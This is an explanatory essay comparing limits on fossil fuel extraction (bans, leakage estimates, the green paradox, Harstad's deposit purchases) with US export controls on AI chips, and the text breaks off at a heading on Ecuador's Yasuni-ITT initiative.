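# Limits on fossil fuel extraction compared with controls on the AI chip supply chain

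## Restricting an input at its source: fossil fuels and AI chips

Burning coal, oil and gas is the largest source of the greenhouse gases that warm the planet. Most climate policies target the burning itself, through emissions taxes, emissions caps, or standards for cars and power stations. A smaller number restrict extraction at the mine or well. These are supply-side restrictions, which limit the production or sale of an input rather than its use or the harm that follows. Similar restrictions apply to the specialised chips needed to train and run large AI systems. Since October 2022, the United States has used export rules to keep the best of these chips out of China. Both the fossil fuel and chip policies restrict an input at its source, but their aims differ considerably.

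A carbon tax is the usual example of a demand-side policy. Suppose a government charges 50 dollars for every tonne of carbon dioxide. A power company that burns coal pays the charge, passes some of it on to its customers, and has a reason to burn less coal or build wind turbines. The coal mine sells less because its customers want less, though the government has not told it to do anything. An extraction ban restricts supply directly. Costa Rica adopted a moratorium on oil exploration and extraction in 2011, so companies may not drill there, whatever price buyers offer. If enough producing countries did the same, oil would become scarcer and more expensive, and drivers would use less of it even without a tax on driving.

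A tax and a production limit both raise the price users pay. The government collects the difference between what buyers pay and what sellers keep under a tax, while producers that are still pumping receive the extra money under a production limit.

Supporters of supply-side policy like it partly because extraction is easier to monitor than emissions. A country may have thousands of chimneys and millions of exhaust pipes but only a modest number of large mines and oil and gas fields, and the companies that run them already measure what they extract, if only to pay royalties. Supporters of AI chip controls similarly argue that restrictions are easier to enforce where there are fewer places to police.

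### Bans, purchases and a treaty

An extraction ban forbids exploration or production in some territory, usually by stopping new licences while letting existing wells keep operating. Newell and Carter (2024), in *Understanding supply-side climate policies*, describe a surge of such bans from 2017, with announcements by France, Belize, Denmark, Ireland, New Zealand, Spain and Germany. They also cite a count of 1,302 supply-side initiatives in 106 countries between 1988 and 2017, but bans are only one of the seven types of measure counted. Until recently, the national bans on oil and gas came mainly from rich countries that had little oil or gas to lose. Colombia has more to lose, since coal and oil make up 40 to 50 percent of its exports, but its government announced that it would approve no new oil or gas exploration.

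A deposit purchase keeps fuel in the ground through payment rather than an order. A buyer, perhaps a group of governments, buys or leases the right to extract the fuel and leaves it unused. Ecuador tried something similar with its Yasuní-ITT Initiative, which offered to leave the oil under a national park untouched if other countries made up part of the lost income, but too little money arrived. Ecuadorians turned to a ban in an August 2023 referendum, in which 58 percent of voters chose to keep the oil in the ground, Newell and Carter report.

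Campaigners have also proposed a fossil fuel non-proliferation treaty, named after the 1968 treaty on nuclear weapons. Its members would agree to stop expanding production and wind down what they already have, so that no country had to act alone.

All three proposals aim to reduce fossil fuel extraction worldwide. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally whether a Danish or an Indian power station emits it, so a policy with this aim seeks a limit on the global total. A single country's ban only contributes to such a limit, because producers elsewhere may pump more to fill the gap, a problem economists call leakage.

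### Compute, AI chips and export controls

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) treats it as one of three technical inputs to AI, alongside data and algorithms. In training, a program works through a very large body of data and adjusts itself until it can do useful things. The trained model then uses a little more compute for each request it answers. Developers have found that using more compute in training generally produces better models. From the early 2010s to 2024, the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months.

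Anyone with a copy of a dataset, algorithm or trained model can make another, but a chip is a physical object that only one company can have at a time and that a seller can withhold. Sastry and colleagues base their case for governing AI through compute on this difference. Large-scale training is also hard to hide, since it often takes thousands of chips in a data centre that uses a lot of power, and regulators can count chips and measure their speed.

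AI chips are processors built for the calculations that AI needs, and they are sold mostly to data centres. Very few firms, in very few countries, can make the most advanced ones. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest patterns. A stage with so few suppliers is a chokepoint, because whoever controls it can stop every later stage. The oil supply has no chokepoint quite so narrow, since dozens of countries produce oil.

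Governments have used these chokepoints mainly through export controls, which require a government licence to send a good, software or know-how to certain places or users. Much depends on how officials treat applications. Under a "presumption of denial", they refuse by default and rarely make exceptions, while under "case-by-case review" an exporter has a real chance of approval. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Department of Commerce, runs the American controls. In October 2022 it barred exporters from selling Chinese organisations the chips most relevant to AI, and restricted the equipment and software that China would need to make its own. It updated the rules a year later.

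The controls depend on who the buyer is as well as where the chips are going. Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirms that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in any country on a list known as D:5. The list covers more than 20 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Iran and North Korea. Exporters therefore need a licence to supply a Chinese firm's data centre in a third country, though they may not need one to supply an American firm's data centre in the same country.

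### Denial and total limits

A restriction of this kind is meant to deny an input to particular buyers while letting others have as much as they like. Sastry and colleagues describe the purpose of chip controls as slowing the technological advance of geopolitical rivals, especially in military matters, by denying them the most advanced compute.

The best evidence for this reading is the set of conditions in a rule that loosened the controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports to China of the Nvidia H200, and of chips with similar or lower performance, from presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, an exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any order from a customer in the United States, that it will not take up factory capacity that would otherwise make equal or better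 chips for American users, and that total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed 50 percent of the number shipped to customers in the United States.

That last condition limits shipments to China to half the number shipped to American customers. If Nvidia has shipped 100,000 H200s to American customers, up to 50,000 may go to China, and the ceiling rises as American shipments do. A limit on the total would have to be a fixed number that also applied to American buyers. The Bureau's stated concern is that the destination country's computing capabilities should not exceed those of the United States.

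In November 2026 the Bureau tightened the controls with the same aim, issuing an interim rule on overseas data centres to stop Chinese and other restricted companies from renting abroad the chips they cannot buy at home. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes the rule's purpose, which is to "undermine the ability of companies headquartered in countries of concern" to train advanced systems on American chips. The Bureau's public statement, which appears in CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026), also refers to preventing circumvention. Neither passage gives reducing the number of chips in the world as a goal.

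The two goals are very different. For example, suppose chipmakers produce 100 units a year, with country A buying 20 and everyone else buying 80.

| | Units made | Country A | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Denial, all refused units resold | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Denial, half of the refused units find no buyer | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Total limit of 80, shared in the old proportions | 80 | 16 | 64 |

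In the second row, country A has no chips, so the government has got everything it wanted from denial. Someone who wanted to limit the world total would call the same result a complete failure, because other buyers took every chip that country A lost and the total is unchanged. In the last row the judgments would be the opposite, because world output is down by a fifth but country A still has most of the chips it had.

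The 20 units are close to a real figure. The research group Epoch AI estimates that China made up 19 percent of Nvidia's data-centre sales while Nvidia could still sell it the H800, a weakened chip designed to comply with the first controls. The H800 was banned in October 2023.

Whether chips are scarce determines which row describes the real market. If customers are queueing and factories are running at full capacity, refusing a chip to one buyer means another gets it sooner, and world output does not change. If factories are idle and there is no queue, the manufacturer may make fewer chips, so the refusal also reduces world output. The January conditions on delayed orders and diverted factory capacity make sense only if chips are scarce, which suggests that American officials had the second row in mind.

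World sales of AI chips show no sign of a cap. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. Epoch AI estimates that it grew even faster in 2023, by a factor of roughly six. Export controls were in force throughout this period, and these figures do not show whether sales would have grown faster without them.

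Chips also differ from fuel in that they last. Leaving oil in the ground this year prevents anyone from burning it this year, whereas a halt to chip sales would leave every installed chip running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of around 20 million Nvidia H100s, a data-centre chip that went on sale in 2022. But this difference matters less when sales are growing quickly. If the capacity sold grows 2.5-fold each year, the latest year accounts for about three fifths of all the capacity ever sold, so a limit on new chips would soon leave the world with much less capacity than it would otherwise have had.

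Among fossil fuel policies, the chip controls are therefore most like an oil embargo, such as the one the United States placed on Japan in 1941. No government has yet adopted the chip equivalent of an extraction ban. Which of the two someone would want depends on what they fear. If they fear that a rival's army will get better AI, denying the rival chips addresses that danger. If they fear that a developer anywhere, including the United States, will build a system that people cannot control, moving chips from Chinese buyers to American ones does little to help and could make things worse.

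The remaining questions are whether the chip controls leave China with much less computing power than it would otherwise have had, and whether the same chokepoints could support a total limit if governments came to want one. Success in denying chips to China would not show that a total limit could work. When a government blocks sales to a rival, its companies lose some sales but can replace many of them elsewhere. A total limit would restrict its own companies and allies, who are the largest buyers.

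### Earlier comparisons of AI with climate and energy policy

Several writers have compared AI policy with climate or energy policy, mostly for other purposes. Perlo (2025), in *After Paris*, compares the international AI summits with the United Nations climate conferences. Route Fifty's *AI is moving fast. Climate policy provides valuable lessons* (2025) recommends the flexible parts of climate governance to AI regulators but warns them about its loopholes and slow politics. Wiener and Rowell (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence and Existential Risk*, draw lessons from climate policy for AI that might threaten humanity's survival. An essay in Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, draws several lessons from energy and climate policy, but none about restricting supply. It argues for acting on small chances of catastrophe, giving communities near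 data centres a share of the benefits, saving part of the industry's profits in a public wealth fund, and planning ahead for displaced workers.

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose applying emissions trading to computation. In an emissions trading scheme, a public body issues allowances, and companies that need fewer than they hold can sell the rest. One allocation rule gives company *i* an allowance A<sub>i</sub> = γ × H<sub>i</sub>, where H<sub>i</sub> is its past emissions and γ is a fraction below one. If γ is 0.9, a company that emitted 100 tonnes receives allowances for 90. Bornstein and Bedi hope that a similar market in AI would reward efficiency, cut emissions and make room for universities and small firms. Their cap is a demand-side policy because it would limit the use of compute, while chipmakers could still produce as many chips as they could sell. *Efficiency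 Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025), which is about AI's energy use, comes closer to the supply side. It mentions caps on energy or materials, at either production or consumption, as a way to stop growing use from cancelling out efficiency gains.

The comparison closest to a total limit on chips comes from nuclear policy. Sastry and colleagues compare compute to uranium in an appendix, and they list "changing the overall pace of AI progress" among the things that governments might do with control over compute. They present this as an option to examine, and say they disagree widely about which of their options would be desirable.

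## What other producers do when one cuts output

Much of the economic argument over extraction limits is about how much of a cut is lost to leakage.

Suppose the world uses 100 million barrels of oil a day, and one country cuts its output by 1 million. At the old price, buyers now want more oil than producers are selling, so the price rises. Some buyers then use less, for example by driving less or choosing an electric car, and oil companies in other countries drill wells that weren't profitable at the old price. The price settles when the drop in use and the other producers' extra output add up to 1 million barrels a day. World consumption therefore falls by less than the original cut, and the other producers' extra output is called leakage.

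Economists measure both responses as elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in the quantity that people buy or sell when the price changes by one percent. If the elasticity of demand is −0.4, people buy 0.4 percent less when the price rises by one percent.

Let e<sub>d</sub> be the elasticity of demand, e<sub>r</sub> the other producers' elasticity of supply, and s their share of the market. If the price rises by x percent, buyers reduce world consumption by |e<sub>d</sub>| × x percent. The other producers raise their own output by e<sub>r</sub> × x percent, which is s × e<sub>r</sub> × x percent of the world total. The two responses together must equal the original cut, so the share of the cut that survives as lower consumption is:

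surviving share = |e<sub>d</sub>| / (|e<sub>d</sub>| + s × e<sub>r</sub>)

The x cancels out, so the share does not depend on the size of the price rise. For the country in the example, s is 0.98. If e<sub>d</sub> is −0.4 and e<sub>r</sub> is 0.5, the surviving share is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.49), or about 45 percent. Of the million barrels, about 450,000 go unused and other producers replace about 550,000. The price rises by roughly 1.1 percent.

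These inputs are illustrative, and the answer changes a lot with them:

| Elasticity of demand | Others' elasticity of supply | Others' market share | Share of the cut that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.5 | 98% | 45% |
| −0.1 | 0.5 | 98% | 17% |
| −0.8 | 0.5 | 98% | 62% |
| −0.4 | 0.1 | 98% | 80% |
| −0.4 | 0.5 | 50% | 62% |

Even a coalition with half of the world's output would lose 38 percent of its cut to leakage. A large market share reduces leakage less than having remaining producers that cannot easily expand, which is why the economist Bård Harstad proposes buying the foreign deposits that a higher price would otherwise bring into use. The same formula applies to chips, where far fewer producers can expand.

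When one country cuts oil output, other producers are unlikely to replace all of it. Full replacement, known as complete leakage, would happen only if buyers used the same amount of oil at any price, or if other producers could supply unlimited extra oil with no rise in price, and neither is plausible. Opponents of extraction limits sometimes argue that leakage is complete, and Prest, Fell and colleagues (2023) note in *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions* that people have used this claim to defend drilling in the United States. But a cut can still achieve nothing if the oil would have stayed in the ground anyway, for example because the field was about to close for lack of profit.

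### Demand-side leakage

Policies that reduce fuel use also leak. If Norwegian drivers switch to electric cars, Norway buys less oil, the world price falls slightly, and drivers in other countries buy more.

If a small country cuts its oil use by 1 million barrels a day, then under the same illustrative elasticities, buyers elsewhere use about 450,000 barrels a day more because oil is cheaper, and producers pump about 550,000 fewer. World oil use therefore falls by about 55 percent of the country's cut, compared with 45 percent for the cut in extraction.

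The two figures must add up to 100 percent. If a country cut its production and its use by a million barrels each, the world price would not move, nobody else would have a reason to respond, and world consumption would fall by exactly a million barrels. In *Climate Policies in a Fossil Fuel Producing Country*, Fæhn, Hagem and colleagues (2014) prove this for a country that trades in oil, coal and gas. So leakage counts against extraction limits only to the extent that it favors limits on use. Extraction limits leak less than limits on use if the world's buyers respond to the price more than its producers do, and they leak more if the producers respond more. A government that does not know which is true can avoid most of the problem by restricting both by the same amount.

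### Estimates of oil leakage

Researchers have to calculate leakage from estimates of the elasticities because they cannot observe it directly. If a well closes in New Mexico and a company on another continent drills a little more, no record connects the two.

Prest and colleagues selected 21 long-run estimates of the elasticity of demand for crude oil and nine of the elasticity of supply from earlier research. The demand estimates range from −0.12 to −0.53 and average −0.33. The supply estimates range from 0.25 to 0.55 and average 0.42. The averages imply that other producers would replace about 56 percent of a small producer's cut.

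They then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly chosen inputs. Each run used a demand elasticity and a supply elasticity from the lists, one oil field to cut back, and another to supply the replacement oil. Data on 586 oil and gas fields, which account for about two thirds of world supply, gave the emissions from each field's oil. World emissions fell in nearly 99 percent of the 1.53 million runs, which covered different types and regions of oil. Leakage averaged about 57 percent.

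The 99 percent figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Every elasticity on the lists has the sign that economic theory predicts, so leakage was below 100 percent in every run, and emissions could rise only if the replacement oil was much dirtier. The more than a million runs also add no information about leakage beyond the 30 estimates used in them. The more useful result is the central estimate that cutting a barrel saves roughly 40 to 50 percent of the emissions from producing, refining and burning it.

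The exact saving depends on which oil replaces it:

net saving = emissions from the cut barrel − leakage × emissions from a replacement barrel

An average barrel of oil causes emissions equivalent to 520 kilograms of carbon dioxide. If leakage is 57 percent, other producers replace 57 percent of the oil that is cut, so cutting an average barrel saves about 220 kilograms when the replacement is also average oil. A barrel from the Canadian oil sands causes 650 kilograms, because extracting and processing the heavy oil takes a lot of energy. Cutting that barrel saves about 350 kilograms if average oil replaces it, but only about 280 if the replacement also comes from oil sands.

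A cut could in principle raise emissions. Light oil causes about 500 kilograms of emissions a barrel, so if oil sands supplied all of the replacement, emissions would rise once leakage passed 77 percent. But buyers of light oil are unlikely to turn only to oil sands. The differences between fields are also limited, because about three quarters of the emissions come from using the fuel, whichever field it came from.

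The ranking of oil fields by emissions depends partly on the period over which methane's warming is counted, because methane warms the planet strongly but does not last long in the atmosphere. With a 100-year period, emissions per barrel from the Permian Basin in Texas and New Mexico are about average. With a 20-year period, they are equivalent to 680 kilograms of carbon dioxide, almost as much as those from oil sands.

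### How leakage grows with time

These estimates describe the long run. In the first few months after a cut, other producers can do very little.

The war with Iran was an unusually clear test of how other producers respond to a cut in supply. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, the closure of the Strait of Hormuz took about 15 percent of the world's oil supply off the market. The price of American crude rose from an average of 61 dollars a barrel in the preceding months to a peak of 115. *What the Iran War Teaches Us about the Price Elasticity of Oil* (Kilian and Patel, 2026) found that American shale producers barely raised their output, though many economists had expected them to respond fastest. Their elasticity of supply in the first month was 0.02. Had it been 0.62, as another recent study estimated, they would have pumped 26 percent more within that month.

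Other producers need time to finish wells and start pumping, so there is almost no leakage at first. A sudden cut still hurts buyers, who need time to change their cars and habits, so the price has to rise a long way. Stored oil fills some of the gap. The war is weak evidence about the effects of a permanent ban, because a company that expects a high price to last only a few months has little reason to invest in new wells.

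*Quantifying supply-side climate policies*, by Ahlvik, Andersen and colleagues, examines companies' longer-term responses to 84 changes in oil production taxes between 2000 and 2019 (54 increases and 30 decreases). For each change, it compares what a company did in the country that changed its tax with what the same company did in other countries in the same years. This separates the effect of the tax from changes in the world oil price or the company's own finances.

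When a country raised its tax by one percentage point, companies spent about 2.6 percent less on exploration there and discovered about 4.3 percent less oil. Output from existing conventional fields, where companies had already paid for the wells, did not measurably change, but output of shale and other unconventional oil fell. There was no sign that companies moved their exploration to other countries.

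Production taxes already restrict the oil supply, even though governments introduced most of them to raise money. They average 21 percent of the oil's value, and Ahlvik and colleagues calculate that this is equivalent to a carbon price of 32 dollars per tonne.

They then put these responses into a model of the oil market and added a further tax of 20 percentage points. If every country adopted it, emissions from oil would be 5 to 7 percent lower in the first five years and 9 to 20 percent lower by the end of the century. If only the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted it, part of their cut would leak:

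| Period | Leakage from an OECD-only tax |
|---|---|
| First five years | 16–37% |
| In 2100 | 58–82% |
| Whole period, 2020–2100 | 47–73% |

The lower figures assume an elasticity of demand of −0.5 and the higher ones −0.2. Leakage starts low because only unconventional producers can respond quickly, and the OECD has more of them than the rest of the world. It grows as companies outside the OECD find and develop new fields. Even so, the tax would prevent 54 to 107 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions by 2100, about two thirds as much as the same tax would prevent if adopted everywhere.

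The evidence on how companies respond to taxes is strong because it comes from what they did after real reforms. The leakage figures are less certain because they depend on the assumption that companies outside the OECD would respond to a higher oil price as companies in the past responded to a lower tax. If companies expected past tax changes to be temporary, they may have responded less than they would to a permanent policy, in which case the true leakage would be higher.

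It could also be lower, because the model keeps the demand curve the same for 80 years, while lasting high prices encourage people to invent substitutes. Holtsmark's *Supply-side climate policy in Norway* cites research on American patents from 1970 to 1994 that found more innovation in energy efficiency when energy was expensive. If scarcer oil leads to better electric cars, demand will fall further than today's elasticities suggest.

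### OPEC's response and Norway's choice

The formula assumes that other producers take the world price as given when deciding how much to pump. OPEC, the group of major oil exporters that coordinates its members' output, may not behave like this. Suppose it has 40 percent of the market and keeps its output fixed whatever the price. In the example of the small country, only producers with 58 percent of the market then respond to the cut, and the share of the cut that survives rises from 45 to 58 percent. If OPEC instead wants to keep the price fixed, it will replace every missing barrel, so none of the cut survives.

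Fæhn and colleagues examined how much this matters for Norway, which produces about 2 percent of the world's oil and uses less than 0.3 percent. They asked how Norway could lower world emissions by 5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year at the least cost, by extracting less oil, using less fuel, or both. To estimate the cost of extracting less, they calculated the profit Norway would lose by stopping production at nine ageing fields. To estimate the cost of using less fuel, they used a model of the Norwegian economy, in which nearly all the reductions came from oil, mostly in transport.

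In the main case modelled for Norway, OPEC chooses its output to earn as much as possible. World emissions then fall by 0.35 tonnes for each tonne of carbon dioxide in the oil Norway leaves unextracted, and by 0.68 tonnes for each tonne it avoids by using less, so restricting use is almost twice as effective per tonne. Yet in the cheapest combination of the two, extracting less accounts for two thirds of the fall in world emissions, because the ageing fields earn little profit and further cuts in fuel use are expensive. Relying on cuts in use alone would more than double the total cost.

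| Assumption | World reduction per tonne of reduced extraction | World reduction per tonne of reduced use | Extraction's share of the cheapest combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPEC maximises its income (main case) | 0.35 | 0.68 | 66% |
| OPEC behaves like other producers | 0.38 | 0.65 | 72% |
| OPEC keeps its output fixed | 0.49 | 0.54 | 87% |
| OPEC keeps the price fixed | 0.01 | 1.03 | 0% |
| Supply is twice as elastic as demand | 0.20 | 0.83 | 25% |
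| Demand is twice as elastic as supply | 0.53 | 0.50 | 90% |

The climate case for reducing Norwegian extraction changes little whether OPEC maximises its income or behaves like other producers, but there is no such case if OPEC adjusts its output to hold a price. The reduction in the main scenario is about 3 percent of Norway's output, or 0.06 percent of the world's, which OPEC could easily replace. A cut by the whole OECD would be much harder for it to replace.

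Holtsmark also discusses research on how OPEC might respond to a European carbon tax. In some models, OPEC cuts its output to keep the oil price high and take revenue that would otherwise go to European governments. She points out that a limit on extraction does not give OPEC the same reason to change its output, so these results do not apply directly.

The Norwegian figures also include a kind of leakage that the simple formula omits. When oil becomes more expensive, some buyers switch to coal or gas, which cancels about 9 percent of the original cut. This is one reason only 35 percent of the cut remains in the main case, compared with about 43 percent in Prest and colleagues' average case for oil alone.

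### The green paradox

Producers' decisions depend on expected future policy as well as the current price, because oil they do not sell today can be sold later. In 2008, the German economist Hans-Werner Sinn argued that owners who expect stricter climate policy may extract their fuel sooner, before it loses its value. He called this the green paradox, because a policy meant to reduce emissions would bring some of them forward.

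Suppose an owner can sell a barrel today at a profit of 40 dollars or wait ten years and make 60. Money earned today can be invested, so the owner discounts later profits. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, 60 dollars in ten years is worth about 45 dollars now, so the owner waits. Then the government announces a future carbon tax that will reduce the later profit to 45 dollars. That is worth about 33 dollars now, so the owner sells today instead.

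This requires a low discount rate. At 9 percent, the later 60 dollars is worth only about 25 dollars now, so the owner would sell today with or without the tax. The owner must also be able to speed up extraction cheaply. But companies must pay for wells and platforms before they can sell any oil, and many of these take years to earn back their cost. Companies that expect future policy to lower demand have less reason to build them, which can reduce output now.

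Kellogg (2024), in *The End of Oil*, modeled the world oil market to see which effect is larger. He assumed a discount rate of 3 percent for Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, because they can borrow cheaply, and 9 percent for all other producers. In the model, demand for oil falls to zero over 75 years. He compared producers who foresee the whole decline with producers who always expect demand to stay where it is.

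In Kellogg's model, producers who foresaw the decline in demand extracted 4.8 percent less oil in total than those who did not. The three Gulf states had a reason to extract sooner, but lower investment elsewhere had a larger effect. When Kellogg changed the model so that investments paid off immediately, foresight raised total extraction by 2.3 percent. When he also gave every producer a discount rate of 3 percent, foresight raised it by 11 percent. A large green paradox therefore requires both conditions, and neither holds for most of the oil industry.

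Evidence from real announcements is mixed. Kellogg cites two studies that reached opposite conclusions about how the 2015 Paris Agreement affected oil producers' investment. Another study found that oil prices usually fell after news of stricter future climate policy. Prices would fall if owners were hurrying to sell their oil, but they would also fall if buyers were investing less in equipment that burns it.

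Supporters of extraction limits reply that the green paradox is mainly a problem for policies that reduce demand. A future carbon tax lowers the price that owners expect to receive, whereas a future limit on extraction raises it by making oil scarcer. Holtsmark cites work by Cathrine Hagem and Halvor Storrøsten showing that if one country commits to extracting less in future, producers elsewhere have a reason to wait and sell at the higher price. Michael Hoel argues that closing off the most expensive deposits has a similar effect. Companies would have extracted these last, so without them the remaining oil has to last longer, and its owners gain more by holding some of it back.

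This reply is convincing for producers outside the country that imposes the limit. Inside that country, whether it holds depends largely on when the limit takes effect. A company that expects a drilling ban in ten years has the same reason to extract quickly as one that expects a carbon tax. An immediate ban on new licences avoids most of this rush, because companies cannot develop fields they have no right to drill. Buyers may also rush, for example by stockpiling chips before an export control takes effect.

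The green paradox and leakage also partly conflict as objections to extraction limits. In the standard model behind the green paradox, owners eventually extract all their oil and choose only when to do it. If that were true, other producers could respond to a cut by pumping sooner but not by pumping more in total, so long-run leakage would be zero. Prest and colleagues reject this model because the evidence for it is weak. They expect producers to leave some oil in the ground for good, with the amount depending on the price. If they are right, leakage is the more serious problem for extraction limits.

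## Paying owners to leave fuel in the ground

A group of governments that plans to cut its own fuel output could first buy the foreign deposits that would otherwise replace that output, and leave them untapped. Harstad (2012), in *Buy Coal! A Case for Supply-Side Environmental Policy*, proved that under certain assumptions these purchases eliminate leakage, and that the only other climate policy the buyers then need is a limit on their own extraction.

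### A market in deposits

Harstad divides the world into a coalition and outsiders. The coalition's members suffer from climate change and act together, as if they were one country. The outsiders ignore the harm and do not regulate fuel. Every country gets a benefit B from the amount of fuel it uses, y, and pays a cost C to extract an amount x. It buys or sells the difference at the world price p:

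payoff = B(y) − C(x) − p × (y − x)

The coalition also subtracts the harm from all the fuel that anyone burns. Let h be the harm from one more barrel.

Countries first trade deposits, then the coalition sets its climate policy, and then the market sets the fuel price. If countries could not trade deposits, the coalition would have only policies that leak. It would do best to divide h between a tax on its own extraction and a tax on its own fuel use. The extraction tax would be h times the share of a cut that survives leakage, apart from any adjustment to move the fuel price in the coalition's favor as an importer or exporter. If h is 50 dollars a barrel and 45 percent of a cut survives, as in the earlier small-country example, the taxes are about 22 dollars a barrel on extraction and 28 on use. Countries outside the coalition would still burn too much fuel because they would pay neither tax.

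Now suppose an outsider owns a deposit that it can extract at a cost of c per barrel. The owner earns p − c by extracting a barrel, and the coalition avoids h if the barrel stays in the ground. Ignoring the effect on the world price, both gain from a sale if:

p − c < h

Among deposits in use, those that are most expensive to extract meet this condition most easily. When extraction costs almost as much as the fuel sells for, the owner makes almost no profit and will sell the deposit for almost nothing. Leaving a barrel from such a deposit in the ground still spares the coalition as much harm as leaving one that is cheap to extract.

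### An example with six deposits

Suppose outsiders own six deposits that can each yield a million barrels a day, and the coalition owns five of the same size. Four of the coalition's deposits cost 40 dollars a barrel or less to extract, and the fifth costs 55. At a price of 60 dollars, the world uses 10 million barrels a day, and it uses a million fewer for every 20-dollar rise in price, an elasticity of about −0.3. Each barrel does the coalition 50 dollars of harm, roughly the value of an average barrel's emissions at 100 dollars a tonne.

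| Outsiders' deposit | Extraction cost per barrel | Owner's profit at a price of $60 | Owner's profit at a price of $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | $50 | $90 |
| B | $20 | $40 | $80 |
| C | $30 | $30 | $70 |
| D | $40 | $20 | $60 |
| E | $55 | $5 | $45 |
| F | $70 | none | $30 |

At a price of 60 dollars, outsiders extract A to E and leave F idle. If the coalition closes its own 55-dollar field, the price rises only to 70 dollars, because F opens at that price. F then supplies half a million barrels a day, which replaces half of the coalition's cut.

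If the coalition buys E and F first, outsiders have only A to D left. They already run these at full capacity, so a higher price cannot make them produce more, which economists call locally inelastic supply. The coalition can then close its own field without leakage.

| Millions of barrels a day | Outsiders' output | Coalition's output | World use | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 5 | 5 | 10 | $60 |
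| Coalition closes its costly field | 5.5 | 4 | 9.5 | $70 |
| Coalition buys E and F | 4 | 5 | 9 | $80 |
| Coalition buys E and F and closes its costly field | 4 | 4 | 8 | $100 |

The coalition has to pay for F even though nobody was using it, because F would open as soon as E closed. It does not need to buy a deposit that costs more than 100 dollars a barrel to extract, because that deposit would stay shut anyway.

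Even the coalition would extract D, although it looks like a bargain at first because its owner makes only 20 dollars a barrel. At the final price of 100 dollars, a barrel from D is worth 60 dollars more than it costs to extract, which exceeds the 50 dollars of harm.

The coalition's bill depends on the fuel price the owners expect. If they expect it to stay at 60 dollars, they may sell E for 5 dollars a barrel and F for almost nothing. If they expect 100 dollars, they will want 45 dollars a barrel for E and 30 for F, or 75 million dollars a day in total. That would equal the coalition's entire gain from the scheme before payment, because it avoids 100 million dollars of harm a day but gives up fuel worth 25 million more than it costs to extract. The outsiders, counting both their fuel users and their producers, also lose 25 million a day before any payment. Any daily payment between 25 and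 75 million dollars therefore leaves both sides better off.

The combined profit of the owners of A to D rises from 140 million to 300 million dollars a day, even though they sell none of their deposits. Economists use the term "rent" for income above what a producer needs to keep producing, and here fuel users everywhere pay it through the higher price. A large exporter may sell the deposits that cost it most to extract cheaply, because it will earn more on the rest. An importer will want more for its deposits, because the fuel it buys will cost more.

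### The theorem

Harstad's theorem generalizes the example. The deposit market is in equilibrium when no two countries could both gain from trading another deposit. In every such equilibrium, the coalition's own best policy leads to the efficient outcome, in which the last barrel is worth the same to users in every country and that value equals its extraction cost plus the harm it does. A single sale can hurt third parties by changing the fuel price, but these side effects disappear once countries have made every mutually beneficial trade.

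Harstad's theorem still holds when countries can invest in clean energy and when some fuels are dirtier than others. It also holds over time, because the coalition begins by buying the deposits that are most expensive to extract. Outsiders then have no marginal fields to rush into production before policy tightens, so the green paradox does not arise.

In every equilibrium of the basic model, countries trade deposits until none of them imports or exports fuel. This is hard to take literally, since it would mean Saudi Arabia selling most of its oil fields to its customers. But the outcome is still efficient with less trade, as long as the coalition owns all the deposits near the margin and produces as much fuel as it uses.

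### Weak points in the assumptions

A country that has sold a deposit on its own territory still controls the land around it, and Harstad warns that its government may nationalize the deposit to recapture the value. He suggests that the coalition could lease deposits instead, paying the owner for each period in which it does not extract. If the owner breaks the lease, the buyer loses only the fuel it has not yet paid for. But leasing makes the owner depend on the buyer's parliament to approve the money each year.

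Buying a deposit outright does not commit the buyer to leaving it in the ground either. In the example, the coalition leaves E in the ground because a barrel would earn 45 dollars and do 50 dollars of harm. If a later government puts the harm at 30 dollars, it will want to open the field and will own the right to do so. The model leaves out this danger because the coalition's estimate of the harm never changes.

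In the model, everyone also knows what each deposit costs to extract. Suppose a seventh deposit, G, costs 110 dollars a barrel, so nobody would open it. If its owner can convince the coalition that the cost is 70, the coalition will pay up to 50 dollars a barrel for nothing. Real buyers would find such claims hard to check, since nobody knows exactly what an undeveloped field will cost. Harstad points out that a higher fuel price also gives even honest owners more reason to look for new deposits and to make extraction cheaper. The coalition could pay them not to search, if anyone could write and enforce such a contract.

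Free-riding among the buyers may be the most serious problem. If ten governments each bear 5 of the 50 dollars of harm, no government acting alone will pay more than 5 dollars a barrel for E, and each would rather the other nine paid. Harstad mostly avoids this problem by treating the coalition as one country. In an extension, several countries suffer the harm and own shares in deposits. The outcome can still be efficient, but it is also possible that nobody buys.

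He also finds that when identical countries can choose whether to join the coalition, only three do so without a deposit market. With one, the number falls to two if the coalition has to compensate whole countries for their losses, because that makes membership expensive. If it has to compensate only the fuel producers, every country may join, provided that demand responds little to the price compared with supply.

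### Ecuador's Yasuní-ITT initiative

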